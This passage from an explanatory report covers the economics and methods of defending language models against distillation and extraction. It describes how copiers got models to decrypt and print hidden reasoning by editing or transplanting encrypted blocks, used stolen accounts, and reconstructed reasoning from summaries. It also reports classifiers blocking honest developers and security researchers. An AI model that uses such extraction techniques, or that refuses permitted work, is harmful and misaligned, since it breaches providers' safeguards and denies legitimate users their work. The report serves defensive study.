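Proof-of-work puzzles matter most where the provider charges nothing. They also burden a thief using a stolen account, because whoever sends the query has to do the work, while charges can be left to the account's owner. But $1,800 in puzzle costs would be trivial for a company that wants to copy a leading model, even if it paid nothing else.

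Resold access may or may not be cheaper than buying from the provider. A reseller who pays the full token price has to pass it on, but one who shares subscriptions or uses stolen accounts can charge much less than the provider.

Hidden reasoning raises the token bill further. Anthropic charges the output rate for the tokens its models spend on reasoning, even when it does not return the text. If a model writes 6,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before a 2,000-token answer, the copier pays 16 cents for the exchange and receives a quarter of the output tokens it paid for. At that price per exchange, the February campaigns would have cost about $2.6 million.

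A provider that wants to double a copier's costs can double its token price. A proof-of-work puzzle with the same effect would cost customers just as much, but the extra money would go to computation instead of the provider. Dwork and Naor avoided charging money so that notes between friends would stay free, but that reason doesn't apply to a provider that already bills its customers.

### Limits and the cost of an account

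A price per token does not stop a copier who can afford it, so providers also limit how much one account can use. Rate limits apply over short periods, such as a minute, and usage caps apply over longer ones. Claude subscriptions, for example, have usage allowances that reset over time, according to Subscription Insider's *Anthropic Refunds Claude Users After Stolen Sessions Drain Usage*. Customers on several plans can pay separately to continue past the allowance.

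Limits make a copier wait or open more accounts. At 100 exchanges a day per account, 16 million exchanges would take about 1,800 accounts working for three months. Limits are much more effective when the provider also closes accounts quickly. If an account can send one request a minute and lasts two hours, it allows at most 120 exchanges, and the copier needs about 133,000 accounts to reach 16 million.

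The copier pays a price for each of those accounts, written earlier as *h*. In the February campaigns, an average account sent about 670 exchanges, which together cost about $27 under the assumptions above. An identity check that cost the copier $27 to get past would have doubled the cost per account. For accounts that last only 120 exchanges, a $5 check would be enough to double it.

Prepayment can add to *h* if a ban forfeits the unspent balance. Anthropic sells non-refundable API credits that expire after a year, although it bills some organisations monthly in arrears. A copier can keep the loss small by buying a few dollars' worth of credits at a time.

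Stolen accounts limit what identity checks can achieve, because their owners have already passed the checks. Subscription Insider reports that malware on customers' computers captured active Claude logins, which someone then used to consume the customers' allowances. Anthropic signed the affected customers out and promised to refund unauthorised charges, so it bore part of the cost. The thefts may have been unrelated to extraction, but someone copying a model would have no reason to pay more for a new identity than for a stolen login.

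### Charging money for leakage

The suggestion by Dziedzic and colleagues to charge more for queries that leak more would remove several faults of the puzzle. A price in money is the same on a phone and on a rack of specialised chips, and nobody has to wait for it. If the provider set the surcharge for each query separately, for example as

price = token charge + *b* × leakage

with *b* a fixed rate in dollars per unit of leakage, copiers would gain nothing by splitting their queries among accounts.

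But a customer would not know the price of a request before sending it, and each bill would reveal how the provider had scored the request. A copier could use those scores to find cheaper queries. An honest customer with unusual requests would pay more each month, much as the hospital in the earlier example waited longer. The scheme also requires a leakage measure for text, which providers lack.

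Token prices already charge somewhat more for answers that are more useful to someone copying a model. A longer answer costs more and gives the copier more text to train on, and a harder question usually takes more reasoning, which the customer also pays for. Price is only loosely tied to usefulness, since a long, dull summary costs as much as an equally long, instructive proof.

### Anthropic's measures against extraction

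In autumn 2026 Anthropic adopted a different kind of charge, based on a judgement about what a request is for. It is one of several measures in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on 12 October. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* groups the measures into controls on where reasoning can go, a two-stage classifier, and sanctions against persistent offenders. All mainly protect the model's reasoning, which copiers value more than its final answers.

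The controls address a weakness in how the API handles long conversations. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains the method that copiers used:

1. Claude reasons about a request, and the API returns the reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block" that the customer cannot read.
2. With the next message, the customer's program sends the block back, together with the earlier messages, the general instructions and the list of tools. Claude needs them all to continue the conversation.
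3. A copier edits the text that comes before the block in a way that gets Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it.

The API now checks that everything before the block is unchanged since Claude produced the block. If anything has changed, the API returns an error, unless the developer has asked it to remove the block and continue. Anthropic also has each block record the one before it, so removing a block from the middle of a conversation invalidates all later ones.

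Anthropic introduced the check for API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because it saw the most abuse among new accounts. On two later models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check applies to every account, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. Under a separate rule on some models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can reuse it.

| Model | Context check, new accounts | Context check, older accounts | Reasoning tied to the account |
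|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | No |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tying reasoning to an account makes a ban more expensive for the copier, because the copier can no longer use any encrypted blocks it has paid for but not yet decrypted. Previously, it could save these blocks and decrypt them from a new account after a ban. A further restriction prevents older models with weaker safeguards from reading the reasoning of newer ones.

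The classifier looks for attempts to make Claude reveal its reasoning. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that it covers both open and indirect attempts, and that Anthropic had internal and external teams attack it and then fixed the weaknesses they found. Anthropic compares the classifier's robustness to that of the safeguards against helping to build biological weapons, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

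The sanctions are bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, in some cases less than two hours after a campaign began.

### What a blocked request costs

Since 24 September 2026, according to Clubic, Anthropic has charged customers for some requests that safeguards block before Claude writes anything. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* gives the rule for each category. Anthropic already charged for the part of an answer that Claude had written before a refusal cut it off, as *Streaming refusals* explains.

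| What the request could do | Charged if blocked before any output |
|---|---|
| Extract the model's reasoning | Yes |
| Help develop competing AI models | Yes |
| Enable biological harm | Yes |
| Enable cyber harm | No |
| Cause other harms under the usage policy | No |

Anthropic says it charges for some blocked requests to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards at scale. It charges in the categories where it measures few false alarms, and says the list may change. Blocked requests in every category count against the customer's rate limits, so repeated probing uses up an account's allowance even when the requests are free.

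The charge covers the tokens in the request, since there is no output. The documentation's example of a refusal has 412 input tokens. Assume an input price of $4 per million tokens, a fifth of the output price assumed earlier. That request would then cost about a sixth of a cent, and a million such requests would cost about $1,650. A copier who sends back a 100,000-token conversation to extract its reasoning would pay 40 cents for each blocked attempt, or less if a discount for repeated text applied.

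How much this adds to the copier's bill depends on how often the classifier succeeds. If a fraction *s* of attempts get through, and each blocked attempt costs *b*, the copier pays on average

*b*(1 − *s*)/*s*

in blocked attempts for every successful one. With the 412-token request and *s* = 50%, that is a sixth of a cent per success. With *s* = 0.2%, it is about 82 cents, and 16 million successes would cost about $13 million in failed attempts alone. Charging for refusals therefore does little when the classifier is weak but can multiply the effect of a strong one. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance. A copier who found one wording that reliably worked would reuse it and pay for very few failures.

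The charge falls on attempts that the provider considers hostile, so it avoids the main defect of a uniform puzzle. But it does nothing against a copier who asks ordinary questions and trains on the final answers, since that copier, like the MixMatch one, pays the same price as an ordinary customer.

### What could explain the fall

Anthropic says early evidence suggests the new methods have cut the data harvested by copiers by about 90 to 99%. Elsewhere in the post, in wording quoted by The Straits Times, it makes the narrower claim that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is 10 to 100 times lower than before. The two ranges are equivalent, but the second claim leaves out final answers, so it would not reflect a copier still collecting millions of ordinary answers.

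The classifier and the controls on reasoning are the most likely causes, because they stop extraction directly. When a copier edits a conversation on a new account, the attempt fails no matter how much they are willing to pay. The charge for blocked requests started only 18 days before Anthropic published its figures. Copiers may have made fewer attempts in response, but the charge is small for short requests unless the classifier was already blocking nearly everything.

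Bans and caps probably contributed too, and the published figures don't separate the effects of each measure. Anthropic introduced the measures in overlapping stages and, according to its Fable 5 billing guide, was already blocking attempts to extract summarised reasoning when the model launched in June. To isolate the effect of the charge, Anthropic could compare extraction attempts per account just before and after 24 September, or compare the categories it charges for with those it doesn't.

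Anthropic measured the figures itself, and KultureGeek points out that no independent auditor has confirmed them. They cover only Anthropic's platform, so copiers may have moved to other providers. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so the count would fall whether some copiers gave up or found a method it cannot detect.

It is also too early to know whether the fall will last. Clubic reports that Anthropic does not know how long the protections will withstand new techniques. Copiers have adapted quickly before. During its campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Using accounts opened before 31 August was one obvious way around the context check on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, but it does not work on the later models.

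Anthropic also says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At the prices assumed here, each trillion would have brought in between $4 million (all input) and $20 million (all output). Two trillion tokens would be more than 60 times the output assumed for the February campaigns. Some of the difference may be input, since a program working through a long task resends the whole conversation at each step. If so, the February copiers may have paid much more than $640,000, and a ten-second puzzle would have added even less than 0.3% to their costs.

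### What developers pay for these measures

Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% for the classifier. At exactly 0.1%, a customer who sends a million honest requests would have 1,000 blocked. At 2,000 input tokens each, those blocked requests would cost about $8 in total, so the missing answers would matter far more to the customer than the charge. A large share of all blocked requests could still be honest. At that rate, if one request in a thousand were an extraction attempt and the classifier caught them all, about half the requests it blocked would come from honest users.

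The errors will also affect some customers more than others. Anthropic lists common prompts that trigger the reasoning category, such as those that give the model a scratchpad to fill in before it answers, or ask for structured output with a field named "reasoning". Developers have long used such prompts to get better answers. A company whose standard template contains one could have requests blocked repeatedly, and pay for each, until it rewrites the template. Anthropic advises changing the prompt and recommends no alternative model for this category.

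Machine-learning researchers face a similar risk, because ordinary work in their field can look like help with a competing model. In June, before the charge began, Fortune (2026) reported that some researchers, including Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, had complained that Anthropic's restrictions on such requests to Fable 5 would slow AI development. Howard proposed instead that the laboratory with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI work, while everyone else kept access. Anthropic then agreed to make the safeguard visible by telling users when it had passed a flagged request to the older model Opus 4.8 and giving API customers a reason for each refusal.

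Anthropic now charges researchers for requests it blocks under this category, and charges them again if another model answers. It limits the extra charges in two ways. For most models, it credits customers so that they don't pay twice to store the same conversation for reuse. It also tries, for about an hour, to send later requests in that conversation straight to the model that answered.

The context check affects more developers than the classifier does, because many honest programs edit earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic lists several that now fail:

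- programs that put the current time or the remaining budget in the general instructions with every request
- programs that add a reminder after each step and delete it before the next
- programs that summarise old messages to save space but keep recent reasoning unchanged
- programs that link to an image, such as the latest screenshot, whose contents change

Clubic reports that several developers had to change their software. They can let the API drop the affected reasoning, but Claude then continues without it, which Anthropic warns can greatly increase the number of output tokens. Customers pay for those tokens, so the check can raise an honest developer's bill even though it isn't a charge. Anthropic offers replacements for most of these edits. Developers who adopt them should also pay less for repeated text, because the API can more easily reuse an unchanged conversation.

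### Charges at other providers

OpenAI protects its models' reasoning by similar means. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an approach that combines adversarial testing, model training, classifiers, API-level protections and investigations of coordinated attempts. The list does not include charging for blocked requests. In an internal test, automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier prompt. On average, they succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

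A charge would begin to matter at success rates like those. If each attempt were a single request with an independent chance of success, a copier would go from fewer than one failed attempt per success to about 500. But an automated attack may involve many requests, and these figures, like Anthropic's, come from the company's own test, so they don't show what a real copier would pay.

Some providers may charge for refusals without intending to deter anyone. In *Issue*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complains that Gemini 3.1 Pro bills for requests it rejects on safety grounds. The user says the earlier Gemini 3 Pro blocked such requests before the model ran and used no tokens, while the newer model reasons about the request and writes a refusal, and the user pays for all of it. If the complaint is right, a refusal there costs more than one at Anthropic, which charges only for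 the input when Claude has written nothing. Someone copying a model from its ordinary answers would rarely incur either charge.

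## Making each answer less useful to a copier

A provider can also raise a copier's bill without raising the price of a query. In the copier's total cost, *N*(*p* + *w*) + *D* + *T*, a puzzle increases *w*. Making each answer half as useful for training a substitute model instead doubles *N*, because the copier needs twice as many answers. For someone copying a language model, this also doubles the token bill, which no puzzle that customers would tolerate could do. Customers would pay nothing extra, provided the answers were still as useful to them.

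That condition is hard to meet because customers and copiers receive the same answers. The provider has to find something in an answer that copiers need and customers can do without.

### Labels and false scores

The oldest method is to return only the label, without the scores. On CIFAR-10, CopyCat CNN, which trains on labels, produced a copy about 13 percentage points less accurate than the one Knockoff Nets produced from logits, though other differences between the attacks may explain some of that gap. Withholding scores barely hinders a copier with suitable pictures, like the one using MixMatch. It does affect customers who use the scores, such as a hospital that sends the scans with the least certain results to a doctor.

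The defence in *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2020) still returns scores, but falsifies them. It uses a stand-in for the copier's model to work out which way a true answer would push that model's parameters during training. It then looks for false scores that push the parameters in as different a direction as possible, within a limit on how far the scores may move. This raised the copier's error rate by up to a factor of 85. Customers also get the distorted probabilities, though the provider can choose to keep the top class unchanged.

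*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2020) proposes a defence that still gives right answers to customers who send ordinary pictures. A detector measures how unfamiliar each query is, and the service mixes the true answer with that of a second model trained to be wrong, giving the second model more weight for more unfamiliar queries. This lowered the accuracy of copies by up to 40% and that of the provider's own model by less than 0.5%. But the defence also gives wrong answers to honest customers who send unusual pictures, and it doesn't stop a copier from getting right answers by sending ordinary ones.

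Copiers found ways around such distortions. If the top class is still correct, they can discard the scores and train on the labels. They can also try to undo the distortion. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Antidistillation Sampling* that if a defence always distorts the same input in the same way, a copier can collect examples and learn the inverse. *D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023) took a similar approach, using one network to detect that a defence was altering the outputs and another to restore them.

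### Noise that grows with coverage

An encoder is a model that turns a picture into a vector, a long list of numbers that describes the picture's contents. Customers train their own small classifiers on these vectors. A vector gives a copier far more to train on than a label does, because it contains so many numbers (2,048 or 1,536 in the experiments below).

Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, built a defence on a difference between customers and copiers of encoders. A customer usually has one task, such as reading house numbers, and so receives vectors that resemble one another. A copier wants a substitute that works for every task, and therefore needs vectors from all over the encoder's output space. The defence works as follows:

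1. The provider sorts each vector it returns into one of 4,096 buckets. The hash function for this job puts similar vectors in the same bucket, whereas the one in Hashcash scatters similar inputs.
2. It records what fraction of the buckets each account has filled, which is the account's coverage.
3. It adds random noise to the vectors, and the noise grows exponentially with coverage.
4. It applies a transformation that it chose at random for that account.

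If *E* is the coverage, the standard deviation of the noise is

σ = λ((α/λ)^(*E*/β) − 1)

where the provider chooses λ, α and β. With the published settings (λ = 10^(−6), α = 1 and β = 0.8), the noise grows tenfold for every 13 percentage points of coverage.

| Buckets filled | Noise σ |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 0.006 |
| 70% | 0.18 |
| 80% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 5.6 |

After 50,000 queries, the customers' pictures had filled less than 30% of the buckets, so the customers received almost exact vectors. Pictures from ImageNet filled about 80% after 100,000 queries. A noise level of about 0.5 is enough to reduce a customer's classifier to guessing, and by then the noise was twice that.

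Coverage is also a fairer measure for long-term customers than the puzzle's running total. The hospital with an unusual scanner drifts further from the reference line with every scan, but its scans would keep landing in the same few buckets, and Dubiński and colleagues found that coverage levels off. Customers with varied pictures, such as a photo library or a company that resells the service for many different tasks, are the ones at risk.

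### Why splitting accounts stops paying

Without the fourth step, a copier could open ten accounts and send a narrow range of pictures from each, so that no account filled many buckets. The transformations make the vectors from different accounts incompatible. One account's vectors may be shuffled or padded with constants, while another's are multiplied by a matrix and added to a fixed vector (an affine transformation). A customer with one account loses little accuracy, because the classifier learns only from transformed vectors. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.41% with no transformation and 90.24% with an affine one. It fell to 88.78% with the transformation that was hardest to undo, which turned the vectors into strings of zeros and ones.

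To combine two accounts, the copier sends the same pictures to both and uses the pairs of vectors to learn a mapping from one account's vectors to the other's. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with 10,000 shared pictures. The next table gives the accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers built on the real encoder or on a stolen copy. The copiers sent ImageNet pictures except where noted.

| User | Queries | No defence | With the defence |
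|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Whole dataset | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| Copier, one account | 50,000 | 65.2% | 35.7% |
| Copier, one account | 100,000 | 68.1% | 12.0% |
| Copier, one account, web pictures | 100,000 | 64.9% | 41.0% |
| Copier, two accounts | 2 × 50,000 | | 39.6% |
| Copier, three accounts | 3 × 33,300 | | 33.9% |
| Copier, six accounts | 6 × 16,700 | | 26.6% |

For a copier with one account, the second 50,000 queries made the copy worse. Beyond some point, then, no number of extra queries from that account helps, so the defence does more than raise *N*. Customers lost less than one percentage point on every task. The defence protects the encoder less on easy tasks. On clothing pictures, classifiers built on the stolen copies still scored about 70%, compared with 89% without the defence.

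With a second account, the copy's accuracy rose from 12.0% to 39.6%, but that is only four points better than one account achieved with half the queries. Further accounts made it worse on CIFAR-10, because each had to spend part of its allowance on the shared pictures. With *k* accounts, *Q* queries each and *s* shared pictures, the number of different pictures the copier gets answered is

*kQ* − (*k* − 1)*s*

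A copier who splits 100,000 queries among six accounts gets answers for about 50,000 different pictures. With ten accounts, the copier gets answers for only the 10,000 pictures sent from every account. Dubiński and colleagues conclude that adding accounts makes extraction impractical, but this follows partly from holding the total at 100,000 queries. A copier who sent 50,000 queries from every new account would get 40,000 new answers from each, so the shared pictures would raise the number of queries per new answer by only a quarter. Whether many such accounts would produce a good copy depends on how well the mappings work, and the main experiments used no more than two accounts of that size.

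Affine transformations may also give less protection than they appear to. Without noise, 2,049 shared pictures would normally be enough to calculate the mapping between two accounts exactly. A copier might even do without shared pictures by training one network with a separate final layer for each account, since each final layer can learn its account's affine transformation. The main experiments tested only remapping.

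Even so, the scheme discourages copiers from splitting their queries across many small accounts, whereas calibrated proof of work encourages it by giving those accounts the easiest puzzles. A small account is nearly useless to a copier under this scheme because its queries are used up on pictures shared with other accounts. The 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported averaged 670 exchanges each, too few to work out even an affine mapping.

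This only works for outputs that the provider can scramble without harming the customer. Customers can use vectors in any consistent coordinate system, but a label such as "cat" must be the same for everyone. A copier can also combine written answers from different accounts, so a language model provider can't use the fourth step, though it could use the measure of coverage. Dubiński and colleagues note that the same estimate could set a price, a delay or a proof of work instead of noise, though a copier could again defeat it with many small accounts if their answers could be combined.

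### Withholding the reasoning

Language model providers also withhold the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Most customers want only the answer, but a copier wants the reasoning too, because a student model (the usual name for a substitute trained on another model's outputs) learns more from a worked solution than from the answer alone.

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared several changes to a model's output and found that only removing the reasoning greatly reduced a copy's accuracy in mathematics, from 67.8% to 31.4%. It did not make the copy worse at writing code, perhaps because a finished program already contains most of what the copy needs to learn.

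Providers usually return a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested how much a summary reveals. They had a weak public model write out full reasoning from the summaries and final answers, then trained a student model on the result. The reconstruction only has to help the student learn, so it need not match the hidden original.

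With the defence in place, the student initially did worse than one trained on the original reasoning, but the gap almost disappeared on the harder mathematics tests after both students were trained further with reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones.

Their explanation is that imitating a teacher widens the range of problems the student can solve in at least one of many attempts, and reinforcement learning then helps the student solve them more reliably. Rough reasoning is good enough for the imitation stage, and reinforcement learning corrects many of the errors.

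The same attack worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. For these models, the researchers used real hidden reasoning for the comparison, which they had extracted and reported to the companies. They also attacked Gemini Flash 3.6 but had no hidden reasoning to compare with, because Google had already fixed the vulnerability.

Reinforcement learning increases *T*, the copier's cost of training, and is the most expensive stage after a language model's initial training. But an ambitious copier would pay for it anyway. In almost every case that Javaheri and colleagues tested, it improved a model more than imitation did, and the two together worked best. They tested only students with at most three billion parameters, and only on mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Where answers can't be checked automatically, reinforcement learning has less feedback to learn from, and withholding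 the reasoning may protect more.

Summaries also stop a model from revealing passwords and similar secrets that appear in its reasoning. However, customers who see only a summary cannot check how the model reached its answer.

### Reasoning that teaches badly

Antidistillation sampling lets the provider show a model's reasoning but makes it poor training data. A language model often has several acceptable next words, and the method favours those that would worsen the performance of a student model trained on them.

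The provider cannot see the copier's student, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy. It picks a benchmark and calculates the gradient *g*, the direction in which changing the proxy's parameters θ would most increase its errors on that benchmark. It needs to do this only once. For each possible next token, it then calculates

Δ = [log *P*(token; θ + ε*g*) − log *P*(token; θ − ε*g*)] / 2ε

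where *P* is the proxy's probability for the token and ε is a small number. The formula compares a slightly worsened proxy with a slightly improved one. If the worsened proxy finds a token more likely, then training on that token moves a student towards the worsened version. The victim model samples the next token with a probability proportional to

exp(log *P*_victim(token)/τ + λΔ)

Here τ is the usual temperature, which controls how random the text is, and λ sets the strength of the poison.

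Suppose τ = 1, the victim model gives two words probabilities of 50% and 40%, and λΔ is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The second word becomes more likely, with a weight of 0.66 against 0.50. If the probabilities had been 99% and 1%, the first word would still be chosen over the second 98% of the time. The method therefore mostly changes choices between words of similar probability, where the change should matter least to a reader.

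Calculating Δ directly would require a separate training step and benchmark run for every word in the vocabulary. The formula needs only two runs of the proxy per token. Savani and colleagues call this overhead minimal, which is true for a large model. But in their experiments, a victim with seven billion parameters used a proxy with three billion, so the two proxy runs would take almost as much computation as running the victim.

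On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, the victim model scored 72% and an ordinary copy scored up to 52%. When the provider accepted a 4% loss in the victim's accuracy, the copy's score fell as low as 40%. Making the text more random, with the same loss of accuracy, left the copy at about 52%. The copier's student model came from a different model family than the proxy, so the provider did not have to guess the student's design.

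Javaheri and colleagues repeated the test, but added reinforcement learning after the imitation stage. Their three strengths of poison reduced the victim's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After imitation alone, the poisoned students were worse than the unpoisoned one. After reinforcement learning, the students given the two weaker poisons did almost as well as the unpoisoned student, and better than a student that had never seen the victim's answers. Only the strongest poison did lasting harm, and at that strength the victim's answers were poor training data for anyone. Javaheri and colleagues think that even a 10% loss would be too much for a commercial service.

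Their student had half a billion parameters and their victim 1.5 billion, so the experiment doesn't settle what happens with large models. It also didn't test the milder setting, which reduced the performance of Savani and colleagues' victim by 4%. But to change the result, the milder setting would have to do more lasting damage than the stronger one did, which seems unlikely.

Later methods try to damage the text less. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites the reasoning after the model has finished it. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, this reduced the copy's accuracy to about 10%, which is close to guessing. A variant that swapped only 30 tokens had little effect. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) concentrates the changes on a few influential passages, so that a copier is less likely to notice them and discard the answer.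 *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) criticises earlier tests for measuring only whether the victim model still answered correctly, because its reasoning must also stay readable.

Javaheri and colleagues know of no earlier study that tested a defence after reinforcement learning, so the score close to random guessing may not persist after such training either. They also expect rephrasing to remove subtle poison, just as it often removes watermarks from text.

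### OpenAI's campaign and its study

Copiers evidently still want the full reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to get it. Like Anthropic, OpenAI gives customers the full reasoning only in encrypted form. The operators tried to get around the encryption, without breaking it, by copying encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asking the model there to decrypt it and write it out.

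According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests on 24 and 25 July, or about four each. No running total of queries, privacy cost or coverage would catch an account that small. OpenAI found the accounts through patterns in their prompts, which eventually led it to a cluster of more than 15,000 users, as The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports.

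OpenAI did not say how many of the requests succeeded. It attributed a core group of the accounts to people associated with Moonshot AI, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. Moonshot had denied in July that it used distillation to make its Kimi K3 model.

In November, OpenAI published a study of how much a copier gains from having a model's exact reasoning. It trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cyber-security. It trained one copy on only the answers, summaries and tool use that a customer sees, and the other on all of these plus the exact reasoning.

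After the first round of training, the student that had seen the exact reasoning usually did better than the one that had seen only summaries. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that after further training, the exact-reasoning student stayed ahead only when it could use the most computation tested per question. With less computation, the summaries student did better. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies the further training as reinforcement learning.

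This is close to what Javaheri and colleagues found, and it comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in the opposite result. The company still concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of dangerous skills. The exception gives that conclusion some support, because someone planning a serious cyber-attack would probably let the model compute for as long as it needed.

The same post contains the test in which extraction of reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54.0% to 0.2%. In a second test, which targeted the reasoning behind the current request, success fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Both tests pool results from six attacking models. OpenAI had trained the newer model to refuse such attempts, added classifiers, and restricted the reuse of reasoning across conversations, models and organisations. The tests compare all these changes together with the old setup, so they can't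 show which change reduced extraction. They also measure how well the reasoning stays hidden, but the study suggests that a copier who trains further may lose little without that reasoning.

These defences also cause problems for developers whose programs edit earlier messages. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* reports that OpenAI's API discards the reasoning that followed an edited message. Anthropic's check returns an error by default instead. Developers will notice an error sooner than they notice that a model has silently lost its earlier reasoning.

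### Compared with puzzles

The table sets these methods beside calibrated proof of work.

| Method | What honest users keep | Who bears the cost | Effect of splitting queries among accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated proof of work | Exact answers | Everyone slightly, unusual users heavily | The copier pays far less |
| Labels only | The top answer | Users who need the scores | None |
| Adaptive misinformation | Correct answers to familiar queries | Users with unfamiliar queries | None |
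| Bucks for Buckets | Almost the same accuracy | Users with varied tasks | The copier wastes queries on shared pictures |
| Antidistillation sampling | Slightly worse answers | Everyone | None |
| Withheld reasoning | Final answers | Users who want to check the reasoning | None |

Puzzles preserve accuracy best because they don't change the answer. This matters most when the provider wrongly suspects a legitimate user. A hospital that gets hour-long puzzles knows something is wrong and can complain, but it may act on poisoned answers. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended a measure that carries the same risk. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* describes it as making targeted changes to responses when a provider suspects malicious distillation.

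Methods that treat every query alike hold up better against a copier with many accounts. They keep no history, so the copier gains nothing by opening a new account. Their drawback is that they can't exempt loyal customers from whatever they remove from the answers. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematician and a copier who both ask for a proof. Leaving out steps would hurt both, and the mathematician could take the question to a competitor.

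They conclude that providers need defences that judge groups of related queries while an attack is under way. As far as they can tell, existing defences mostly recognise an attack afterwards. They make an exception for whole subjects that a provider can reasonably refuse. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocks many cyber-security requests, including those from honest security researchers. The blocking reportedly frustrated a rival that wanted to copy the model's skills in that field.
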